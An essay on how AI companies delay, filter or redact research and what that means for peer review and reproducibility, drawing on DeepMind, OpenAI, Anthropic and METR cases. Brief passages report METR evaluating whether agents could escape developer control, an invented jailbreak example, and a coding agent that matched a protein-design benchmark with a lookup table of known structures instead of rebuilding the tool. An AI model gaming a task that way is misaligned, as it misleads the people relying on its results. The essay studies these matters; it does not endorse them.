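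Preventing misuse is a reasonable argument for launching a product before publishing the research behind it. A company can filter what a product does, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can't recall a paper. Offering a voice generator with safeguards and explaining it later could be safer than publishing the method immediately. But delaying the paper until after launch doesn't require the safeguards to work before the launch, or even before the paper comes out. It also puts a risky method into use before outsiders can study it. OpenAI did the reverse with GPT-2, publishing the paper while it held back the full model.

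If a method is too dangerous to describe, the company should also ask whether it is safe to ship. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports such concerns about unreleased models at both companies. A delay for safety reasons would hold back the product as well as the paper.

The race claim also gives weak support to product-first publication. Bostrom argues that a lead is valuable because the leader can use it for safety work, but a company that holds a paper until launch uses at least part of its lead to get a product to market. The launch may then speed up the race more than the paper would have. Soares contrasted DeepMind's quiet with big public releases such as ChatGPT and GPT-4. ChatGPT came out without a research paper of its own, and Google released a rival within four months.

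The table applies each criterion to four invented results. The entries are judgements, and details could change them.

| Result | Waiting for a product | Preventing misuse | Slowing the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better night photographs on a phone | Hold until launch | Publish | Publish |
| A much cheaper way to run a chatbot | Hold until launch | Usually publish | Withhold, even after launch |
| A trick that makes any company's chatbot give dangerous instructions | Never publish, since it will not become a product | Hold until the companies have a defence | Publish |
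| A test that shows when a model is deceiving its users | Hold until a product uses it | Publish, unless it helps people evade detection | Publish |

### When both motives favour secrecy

A defender of the labs could reply that a delay can reduce risk whatever the company's motive. For example, until the launch, Google would want to hide the cheaper chatbot method from OpenAI to protect its sales, and somebody worried about the race would also want it hidden.

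For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and asked whether labs would keep models that can do AI research for internal use. Competitive advantage came up as a reason for doing so in 12 interviews, and security or the spread of capabilities in six. The security category also included a competitive motive, since it covered both distrust of other users and the worry that rivals would copy a model by training on its answers. The interviews were about models, but labs have much the same reasons for keeping papers private.

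The same researchers' most frequent concerns included the concentration of power and rapid progress in secret, and almost all of them favoured some form of transparency. In *If it's not safe for the public*, a post from November 2026, Brinton argues that the gap between what labs have internally and what they release intensifies the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing can also cause secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. A lab that cites the race as its reason for withholding a paper may therefore be making the race worse.

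Decisions about whether to publish a result are better evidence of a company's motive when safety and commercial interest favor different choices. A company guided by safety would sometimes publish a commercially valuable method because it made AI safer, and would sometimes keep a dangerous one out of its own products. Anthropic did something like the first when it published Constitutional AI before releasing Claude. One case isn't enough to show a policy, and outsiders rarely learn of a dangerous method that a company decided not to use.

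### An exemption for safety research

Safety research has the strongest case for exemption from these delays. Although Bostrom worried about openness, he wrote that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", provided it didn't reveal too much else. An exemption on those terms would let researchers publish defences, tests and evidence of risk when the work is ready, whether or not a product uses it. They could still withhold details of an unpatched flaw for a set period, as security researchers do.

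Deciding what counts as safety research is hard because some of it, such as RLHF, also improves the product. Sometimes researchers can separate the safety finding from the commercial method by publishing a test and its results without saying how the company trained the model. When they can't, someone has to decide how to classify the work, and a manager protecting a product launch has a reason to call it commercial.

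OpenAI's charter and Anthropic's statement on capabilities research both treat safety research more favourably, which comes close to exempting it from delay. But neither document commits the lab to publishing a finished safety paper by a particular date.

Google's position is less clear, because a safety study of Gemini could count as "strategic" and published accounts don't establish whether it would be exempt from the embargo. Carlini's struggle to get his papers approved suggests that security research, at least, was not automatically exempt.

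On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They committed to internal safety controls, outside audits and regular meetings on standards, but Gan points out that the accord doesn't require them to publish the audit results. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) had already proposed that labs work together on safety research. Labs that shared a defence privately could quickly add it to their models, but university researchers would have no way to check that it works.

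## When the unpublished findings are unfavourable

A company can also hold back a paper because the results make it look bad. This can mislead readers even if every paper the company publishes is true, because readers can judge a product only by the studies they see.

Suppose a company's researchers finish 20 sound studies of its chatbot, half of which favour the product. In publication review, managers approve all ten favourable studies but only four of the others. Readers then see 14 studies, of which 71% are favourable, compared with 50% of all 20. A referee could check all 14 and find nothing wrong, because each study is sound on its own.

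More generally, let f be the share of finished studies that are favourable, a the share of favourable studies that managers approve, and b the share of unfavourable studies that they approve. The favourable share of what readers see is

f × a / (f × a + (1 − f) × b)

In the example, f is 0.5, a is 1 and b is 0.4. For a given f, the favourable share of published studies depends only on the ratio of a to b. It would still be 71% if a company published half of its favourable studies and a fifth of the rest. If the company published a tenth of each kind, the share would, on average, match the true figure of 50%.

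Delay can skew the published record too, even if the company eventually publishes everything. If researchers finish one favourable and one unfavourable study every month, and the company publishes the favourable ones immediately but holds the unfavourable ones for six months, readers will have seen 12 favourable studies and 6 unfavourable ones after a year, so 67% are favourable. After five years the share falls to 53%. But if the company replaces its chatbot every six months, each unfavourable study still comes out after the version it tested has been replaced.

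Chance differences between studies give a company more favourable results to choose from. If a product does some harm and each study has an 80% chance of detecting it, about 4 studies in 20 will miss it. If the company published only those four, every published study would suggest that the product was safe, even though each was done honestly. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) lists this kind of selective publication among the ways companies can influence science without fraud.

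Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of a paper by Facebook employees, which reported that hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several key accounts at once. They knew of no published Facebook research on a measure that had failed or made things worse, so outsiders can't tell whether the bans were the company's first attempt or the first one that worked. Bak-Coleman and colleagues thought the second was more likely, but had no internal records to prove it.

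A company can also bias its record by holding favourable results to a looser standard of proof than unfavourable ones. Meta counted one benefit to users' well-being as real at p < 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than 10% of the time. In a collaboration on the 2020 American election, researchers found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who had left the platform. The p-value was 0.015, but it rose to 0.076 after they corrected for having tested many outcomes, and they reported no significant effect. Correcting is good practice, but at p < 0.1 the same result would have counted as evidence that the platform changes votes.

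### Papers on Gemini and ChatGPT

In April 2025, the Financial Times revealed DeepMind's six-month embargo and alleged that the lab had also blocked some papers outright. According to ITdaily, these included comparisons unfavourable to Gemini. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A former employee told the Financial Times that one blocked paper described security flaws in ChatGPT, and that DeepMind worried publishing it would look like a hostile tit-for-tat.

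Besides DeepMind's public reply, a person close to the lab told the newspaper that it does not block papers on security flaws, and that it routinely publishes them after giving the affected company a chance to fix the flaws. The two accounts could both be true if DeepMind first delayed the paper to allow for fixes and then lost interest in publishing it, but outsiders can't check because nobody has publicly identified the paper.

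Hiding ChatGPT's flaws would help a competitor, so the ChatGPT allegation is hard to explain as a company simply protecting its own product. But if Google and OpenAI each kept quiet about the other's faults to avoid a quarrel, the published record would lead readers to think both chatbots safer than they are. Each lab is unusually well placed to find the other's mistakes because it has expertise and computing power that most universities lack.

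Google faced a similar accusation before the embargo. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who helped lead its research on AI ethics, left after managers told her to retract a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru said Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean told staff that the paper left out relevant research and that reviewers had only a day's notice. The paper came out the following March.

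Dean's reply raises a difficulty with all these cases: some papers deserve to fail review. But a review process can be biased even when the reason for refusing a particular paper is fair. If managers demand an extra experiment from every author with unfavourable findings and approve favourable ones without it, each refusal may look reasonable by itself.

### OpenAI's economic research

The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025, frustrated by limits on what its economic research team could publish. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* summarises a WIRED investigation into the matter. According to WIRED's sources, Cunningham wrote in his farewell message of a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". The sources said at least one other member of the team had also left, and alleged that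 OpenAI had become reluctant to release work on economic harm AI might cause, such as job losses.

OpenAI disputed this account. A spokesman told WIRED that the team produces rigorous analysis of disruption as well as benefits. In a message to staff after Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, argued that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects but, as the company putting AI into the world, should also build solutions. That is a reasonable ambition for a company, but as a rule for publication review it would delay a study of job losses until someone had a remedy.

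The public evidence includes neither a named paper that OpenAI refused to publish nor a count of refusals. The company did publish some of the team's research, including a study of how people use ChatGPT that Cunningham co-wrote. Brundage's earlier departure, in 2024, gives the complaint a little support. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he gave "more freedom to publish" as one reason for leaving, though he still called OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work. He wanted to do policy research, which suggests the limits extended well beyond model design.

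### What outside evaluators may publish

If a company's own researchers can't publish bad news, outside evaluators might. These organisations test a company's models or examine its safety claims, often using information that isn't public. Cunningham now works for one of them, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, according to its staff page, *Tom Cunningham*.

An evaluator that needs confidential information must also accept conditions. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

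The companies worried that evaluators working inside their offices might carry secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone from working at two labs at once. Neither measure requires control over the evaluators' reports. But another person told Reuters that to judge a model's risk, an evaluator may need information the labs regard as crucial intellectual property, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

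*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods, findings and publications. It keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators may say when the cuts are large.

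Anthropic's exception for new firms matters because a new firm has the most to lose from a dispute with the company. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, so a firm that wants a second contract has a reason to soften its first report, even if the company doesn't edit it.

METR has been open about this pressure. It studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape their developers' control. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses that the evaluators sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. The evaluators also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The companies had no right to approve the report, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before clearing its information for release. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company took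 part and withdrew, just as they can't count the missing studies in the worked example.

METR's terms and the resulting cuts have varied a good deal.

| METR's work | What the company could do | What it removed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, 2025 | Review and approve the report | Details of a checklist, long extracts of the model's reasoning and context on an interim report; no effect on the conclusions, according to Sato of METR |
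| Study of four companies, February–March 2026 | Leave silently; redact its own non-public information | Some supporting details, which METR flagged only if it thought them highly relevant |
| Review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part | Nothing |
| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

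A right to veto doesn't always lead to censorship. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but did not alter any conclusions. In a review released in May, METR (2026) sharply criticised Anthropic's February risk report, the company's own account of the dangers its models pose. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found that the report's evidence didn't establish this. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

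### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The November assessment is the clearest case of a company allowing a conclusion to be published while withholding the evidence for it. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times would not have surprised them.

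Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR's evaluators had found most informative, citing the risk of speeding up other developers. The agreement behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) let the evaluators disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether their findings depended on the redacted evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists what METR saw but couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

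The remaining evidence is mostly an index of benchmark scores. In METR's preferred analysis, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analytical choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. A reader with only the index could believe that progress has barely sped up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence for acceleration is stronger. He also points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration can continue.

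METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have disagreed with the evaluators about the same figures. Cotra (2026) had argued in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that an auditor's verdict is useful when everyone agrees what to measure, but that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. In her view, other researchers can't help to develop those methods if the evidence stays private. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views.

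Still, the redactions are weak evidence that Anthropic was hiding bad news. The company gave METR unusual access and let it publish a conclusion that many people found alarming. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer cuts but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. It is also hard to say whether the hidden evidence would help or hurt the company, since fast progress pleases investors but worries people concerned about safety.

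Anthropic's wording in August is harder to defend. Its public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was true if the figure was 1.97, but it left out how close Anthropic's estimate was to two and how unsure the company was.

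METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic allowed METR to publish that disagreement too.

Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned examination of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached any conclusion by then. METR later acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

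### DeepMind's contracts

Employees who think a company is hiding a finding can sometimes resign and speak about it. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported a protest at DeepMind in Britain against a contract clause that bans criticism for life. Two researchers had resigned in October over Google's military work, and IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) says their resignations prompted colleagues to check their own contracts. According to Wilkins, dozens joined an internal group to discuss the clause, which some compared to Orwell's "1984".

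The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that Google dropped the clause for new hires, said it wouldn't enforce it against former staff, and told the Post that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety. One employee replied that if Google can't enforce the clause, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people". Google could address this by releasing current staff from the clause in writing, as the protesters want. An assurance to a newspaper protects a former employee much less than an amended contract.

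The clause is a non-disparagement agreement. Unlike a confidentiality agreement, which covers private information such as how Google trains Gemini, it can cover criticism based entirely on public facts. A former researcher who compared published test scores and concluded that Gemini was less safe than a competitor would reveal no secret, but might still breach the contract. British law voids any term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as reporting a danger to health and safety to a regulator, but disclosing an ordinary unfavourable research result might not qualify.

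### Telling a secret from a suppressed finding

A trade secret is valuable because competitors don't know it. A company suppresses a finding when it hides the result because of how customers, regulators or the public would react. A paper can contain both a trade secret and an unfavourable finding, for example if it explains a new training method and shows that the method makes a chatbot lie more often. The company could remove the training details and still report the lying. If it refuses to publish even the finding about lying, protecting the method is a poor explanation for withholding it.

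By this standard, protecting trade secrets is a weak reason to block a comparison of Gemini with other public models, since anyone with access to the models could run the same tests. It is an even weaker reason to block a study of AI and employment. Estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic are much more plausibly trade secrets, because they could show a competitor which kinds of research are productive.

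The best evidence would come from a company's publication review records. In the worked example, managers withheld six papers and all six were unfavourable. If they had chosen six of the 20 without regard to the results, the chance that all six would be unfavourable is 210 in 38,760, or about 0.5%. The managers might still have an innocent explanation if reports of failures tend to reveal more about a model's design. An investigator would therefore compare papers with similar technical details and check whether the favourable ones were approved faster or with fewer demands for changes.

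If outsiders knew that the company had finished 20 studies, and could see 10 favourable and 4 unfavourable ones, they could work out that between 50% and 80% of all 20 were favourable. Without the total, they couldn't set any useful limits on that share.

Managers' written reasons would also help show whether a paper was held back to protect a secret. If a manager writes that a competitor could copy a certain step, the concern is probably secrecy, and the authors can test this by offering to cut the step. An objection that the paper would look hostile, as DeepMind's managers allegedly said of the ChatGPT study, has nothing to do with secrecy.

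Technical secrets lose their value over time. If Anthropic releases the redacted figures once competitors can no longer use them, that will also support its explanation for the redactions. Later disclosure can't provide such evidence for the abandoned check on computing power, because METR never reached a result that Anthropic could release.

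## Peer review and reproducibility when the paper comes late

If a company ships a method before publishing it, referees don't read about it until customers already rely on it. Their comments can still improve the paper, but come too late to influence most of the decisions behind the product. How much that matters depends largely on what other researchers can check for themselves, and how soon.

### What referees can still change

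Referees mainly influence what a paper claims. After a product launch, they can still ask the authors to add a missing comparison, report how uncertain a result is, admit a limitation or drop a conclusion that the experiments don't support. They can also request details that another lab would need to reproduce the work.

Referees can't redesign an experiment that is over. Suppose a company tried a new feature on some of its users for a week and then gave it to everyone. A referee may think the trial should have lasted six weeks, but no users are left without the feature to compare with. Referees also can't examine an early version of a model that the company has since deleted. If they find a flaw in the method, the company decides whether to repair the product. Referees read manuscripts in confidence, so customers may never hear about the flaw.

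Releasing the product before the paper also weakens the referees' bargaining position. A university researcher may need a paper in a leading journal to get a job or a grant. A company with a popular product loses only some prestige if the journal rejects its paper, and it can post the manuscript on its own website the same day. Referees can force a change only if the editor backs them and the company wants the journal's approval enough to comply.

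### Three ways to check a result

Outsiders can check a paper's reasoning, reproduce its results by rerunning the developer's system, or replicate them by rebuilding the method independently. Each test needs different information from the developer.

| Test | What outsiders need | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the reasoning | A full account of the method, the comparisons, the number of trials and the results | Unfair comparisons; conclusions that go beyond the evidence | Wrong numbers that look plausible |
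| Rerunning the authors' system | The program, trained weights, inputs, settings and type of hardware | Miscalculated results; settings that the paper left out | Mistakes built into the program |
| Rebuilding the method | A full description, the training data or a way to collect similar data, and enough computing power | Results that depend on a quirk of the original program or data | The cause of a mismatch, which may lie in either version |

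Researchers can rebuild published work without the original code, which avoids copying its mistakes, but they need a much fuller paper to do so. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked four AI coding agents to rebuild published biology tools without the code, using either the abstract or the whole paper. The agents also got the original training data and 12 hours on one graphics processor.

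One of the tools was ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences to fit a given backbone. Having the full paper instead of the abstract raised every agent's average score by 5 to 9% of the original tool's score. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, matched the original tool when given only the abstract. An attempt cost about $19 on average. But ProteinMPNN's code is public, and the agents may have remembered some of it from training. A second tool had a public paper but no public code, and all four agents roughly matched it on the only measure that counted, how many molecules were chemically valid.

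The hardest tool, RFdiffusion3, generates new protein backbones. GPT-5.6 Sol equalled its score by making a lookup table of known structures instead of rebuilding the tool, and 86 to 98% of its "new" backbones were nearly identical to existing ones. A rebuilt system therefore has to match the original in several respects before the result counts as replicated.

Muthupandiyan and colleagues concluded that developers may need to be more careful about what they release, because cheap rebuilding could wipe out a tool's commercial value. Cheap rebuilding also makes a complete paper more useful to science. If an agent can attempt a rebuild for the price of a meal, the main obstacle to testing many smaller tools is a missing description or missing data.

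### AlphaFold 3: paper in May 2024, code in November

AlphaFold 3 predicts the shape that proteins form with other molecules, such as DNA or a drug. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs, previewed the model online in October 2023, when Isomorphic was already using it in its work. *Nature* received the paper that December and published it on 8 May 2024. The paper came with pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps that a computer can't run, and with a free website for non-commercial predictions.

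One of the referees, Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, had repeatedly asked for the code and never got it. He and nine other scientists submitted a protest letter to *Nature* on 14 May. In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues complained that the website allowed only ten predictions a day and did not accept new drug-like molecules, although a central claim of the AlphaFold 3 paper was that the model could predict how such molecules bind. They thought the level of disclosure suited an announcement on a company website.

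The daily limit alone ruled out most independent testing. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reports that one standard test set contains 428 complexes of a protein and a small molecule. Even if the website had accepted them all, a researcher with one account would have needed 43 days to run each once.

*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said the journal sometimes accepts that authors can't share code openly, and that it weighs factors such as biosecurity. In those cases it asks for an alternative, such as pseudocode for the referees. Biosecurity is a reasonable argument against releasing a program to the public, but a much weaker one against showing it to a referee who has agreed to keep the manuscript confidential.

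ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion piece from that July, suggested that DeepMind should have released the work only as a preprint until it shared everything needed to reproduce it. Outsiders would have had the same pseudocode, but a leading journal would not have endorsed results that its own referee could not test.

Days after the paper appeared, DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli promised academics the code and weights within six months. By early June, some researchers were already planning fully open versions, as Callaway (2024) reported in *Who will make AlphaFold3 open source?*, and in September the start-up Chai Discovery released a similar model, Chai-1. DeepMind released the code and weights, as promised, on 11 November, 187 days after publication. The terms allowed only non-commercial use, and Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told colleagues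 that anyone who wanted the weights had to apply and wait two or three days for approval. Abramson, Adler and colleagues' *Addendum* (2024), published in *Nature* on 27 November, describes the release as inference code, the part that runs a trained model.

Meanwhile, a team led from MIT had rebuilt the method, starting from the description in the AlphaFold 3 paper's supplement. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2024) posted the first version of *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* on 20 November, nine days after DeepMind's release. Turning the pseudocode into a working program had taken months, as the protesters had warned.

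The supplement was good enough for outsiders to question the design as well as copy it. Wohlwend and colleagues noticed that one type of layer lacked the usual shortcut for carrying information past it, and adding one improved results in small-scale tests. They also reordered some steps and weighted training errors differently. The finished model reached the accuracy reported for AlphaFold 3 with about a quarter of the computing time. Unlike DeepMind, they released the training code and allowed commercial use.

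Boltz-1 supports the claim that a model of this general design can be very accurate, but it differs from AlphaFold 3 in many details, so it can't confirm each number in DeepMind's paper. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* later found that AlphaFold 3 generally beat both Boltz-1 and Chai-1 at predicting how antibodies and immune-cell receptors bind to their targets. Boltz-1's lower accuracy might come from the MIT team's changes, its shorter training or something the supplement left out, and the scores alone can't show which.

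With the original program, outsiders could also investigate questions that DeepMind had not. In *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, Pazienza (2026) tested whether AlphaFold 3 gives the same answer on different chips. The program produces five candidate structures for each random seed, a number that fixes its random choices, and ranks the one with the highest confidence score first. Pazienza kept the inputs, weights, seeds and settings the same and switched between two generations of Google's TPU chips. A different candidate came first in 18% of 300 predictions.

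Rounding is the likely cause. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it rounds back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, so their totals can differ slightly. When two candidates have almost equal scores, that difference can change which one ranks higher.

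Changing the chip was harmless for most purposes, since the predicted structures barely changed. The top answer switched between correct and incorrect in fewer than 4% of predictions, compared with about 10% when Pazienza changed the seed. But people who rerun a system need to decide in advance what counts as the same result. They could require identical files, the same top answer, or only a top answer that is equally right or wrong. They also need to know which chip the authors used, and there was no warning in AlphaFold 3's documentation or output that the chip could matter.

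The whole study used 20,983 runs of the program. At ten a day on DeepMind's website, those runs would have taken about five years and nine months.

Researchers with access to a working model can also try inputs designed to expose a weakness. According to *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens*, a review of the field, Masters and colleagues altered the pocket where a molecule binds to a protein. They replaced its amino acids with glycine, which removes most of the contacts holding the molecule, or with phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the space. AlphaFold 3 still tended to put the molecule in its old place, which suggests that it was partly reproducing examples from its training data. A referee could suspect this from reading the paper but would need to run the model to show it.

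### AlphaProof: announced in July 2024, described in November 2025

AlphaProof is a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In July 2024 DeepMind announced that AlphaProof and a geometry program had together reached silver-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The full account, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* by Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* on 12 November 2025, almost 16 months later.

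DeepMind published AlphaProof's proofs with the announcement, so mathematicians could check them immediately, though not how the system had found them. AlphaProof was not a consumer product, so this was a partial disclosure followed by a late paper, rather than a paper held back until the results were in a product.

The paper explained how AlphaProof was trained. A language model translated about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million formal ones. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove them, learning from each attempt that Lean accepted. For the hardest competition problems, it generated many variants of the problem and trained on those before returning to the original.

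Hubert and colleagues also measured the gains from more search and from training on variants. Extending the search time on one chip from two minutes to 12 hours, a 360-fold increase, raised the share of problems solved in two test sets by over 10 percentage points. Training on variants added another 15 points but used hundreds of chip-days per problem. These figures, which a list of correct proofs doesn't contain, matter to anyone deciding whether to build a similar system.

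Rebuilding AlphaProof would be expensive even with a perfect description. Its main training phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, which would cost about $5.7 million at the $2.97 an hour that Pazienza lists for renting the same type of chip, not counting failed attempts. Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that universities should stop competing with corporate labs at the technological frontier and concentrate on judging the quality and reproducibility of research. But fully replicating a system this expensive would require much the same resources as competing.

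The field's methods had also changed before the paper came out. In July 2025 an advanced version of Google's Gemini reached the gold-medal standard at the next Olympiad, working in ordinary language instead of Lean. Referees could still make the account of AlphaProof clearer, but other labs had spent more than a year choosing their approaches without the paper.

### SynthID-Text: tested on Gemini's users before the paper

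SynthID-Text puts a hidden statistical mark in text written by a language model. A model normally picks each word, or piece of a word, partly at random from a list of likely candidates. SynthID-Text uses a secret key to score the candidates and favours those with higher scores. Someone with the key can later test whether a passage contains more high-scoring words than would be expected by chance.

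Google said in May 2024 that it was adding a watermark to Gemini's text. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the watermark, appeared in *Nature* about five months later, on 23 October.

Part of the evidence came from Gemini. Google compared users' ratings of nearly 20 million responses, some with the watermark and some without, and found no sign that the watermark made the text worse. Outsiders can't rerun that experiment because only Google controls Gemini's traffic.

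A smaller version would be far less precise. If a share p of responses get a thumbs-up and each group contains n responses, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups is roughly

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

If p is 1% and Google split the responses equally, with 10 million in each group, the margin is about 0.009 percentage points. A university with 1,000 in each group would have a margin of 0.87 points, almost as large as the 1% rate.

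In this case, deploying the method before publishing produced evidence that no laboratory study could have matched. Google also released code for the watermark, so others can run it on open models, measure how well detection works and ask people to compare marked and unmarked text. They have to trust Google only about what happened in Gemini. Referees could question the analysis or ask for a breakdown by language, but they could not ask the Gemini users a different question. A thumbs-up measures overall satisfaction, and users might not notice a small loss of variety in the wording.

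### DeepSeek-R1: posted in January 2025, reviewed by September

DeepSeek's R1 paper came out early but was peer reviewed late. DeepSeek released the weights on 20 January 2025 and posted the preprint two days later. The main finding was that a model could learn to reason at length when rewarded for correct final answers that a program could check. On problems from an American school mathematics competition, this training raised accuracy from about 16% to over 70%.

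DeepSeek did not release its training data or training code, so outsiders could run the model but had to recreate its training. Within days, researchers at Berkeley reported that they had spent less than $30 to produce a similar effect in a small model that played a number game. On 28 January, Hugging Face began a public project to recreate the missing data and code.

*Nature* received the manuscript on 14 February, accepted it on 17 July and published it on 17 September. Eight referees assessed it, and in response DeepSeek toned down language that made the model sound human, explained more about its training data and added material on safety. The journal also published the referees' reports, so readers can see what the review changed.

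The referees had no more power over the product than they would have had at Google. Millions of people had used R1 before the review ended, and DeepSeek had replaced it with an updated version in May. But the January weights were still available, so anyone could test the exact model the paper described. Late review did much less harm than a late paper would have, because other researchers had spent those eight months running the model and rebuilding the method.

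### Industry's share of conference papers

Four cases can't show whether companies in general are publishing less. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, offer broader data, from a December 2025 study of 49,811 papers at ten leading AI conferences. They counted a paper as industry-funded if its acknowledgements named a company as a funder. The share of such papers rose to about 11% in 2020 and then fell by 14%, to about 9% in 2022. (The rounded shares would give a fall of 18%, so the 14% presumably comes from more exact ones.)

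By 2021, by contrast, other AI papers were citing industry-funded work more often than expected from its share of the literature. From 2018 to 2022, the median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with no funding.

Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% and 2% for the other groups. That comparison is less reliable because the percentages match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. The h5-index is the largest number h for which h papers from the past five years have at least h citations each. It grows more slowly than the number of papers, so dividing by the number of papers favours the smallest group, the industry-funded one.

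The falling share doesn't measure delay. A paper that a company held for six months and then presented counts the same as one it submitted at once. The share can also fall without any change in company behaviour. If companies fund 110 of 1,000 papers one year and 110 of 1,222 the next, their share drops from 11% to 9%. An in-house paper also may not list the employer as a funder, in which case the study could count it as unfunded.

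Rising citations are just as ambiguous. Companies may be doing better work or releasing more software that many papers cite. They may also be publishing only their strongest results, which would raise average citations per paper while they withheld more research.

The biggest limitation is that the data end in 2022, before Google reportedly told researchers to wait for products and before OpenAI left the method out of its GPT-4 report. The data also omit NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies are moving from conferences to their own websites and preprints. This is plausible, but both of their examples, the LLaMA and GPT-4 reports, date from 2023.

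### Whether use by millions is a better test

Companies could answer that a product with millions of users gets a harder test than three referees can give it. For some claims this is true. If a fault appears once in every 100,000 uses, the chance of its appearing at least once in N uses is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)ᴺ

If a fault occurs once in 100,000 uses, a referee who tries the system 100 times has a 0.1% chance of seeing it, but it is almost certain to appear in a million uses. Users also try things that no referee would think of, on old phones, in many languages and sometimes with bad intentions.

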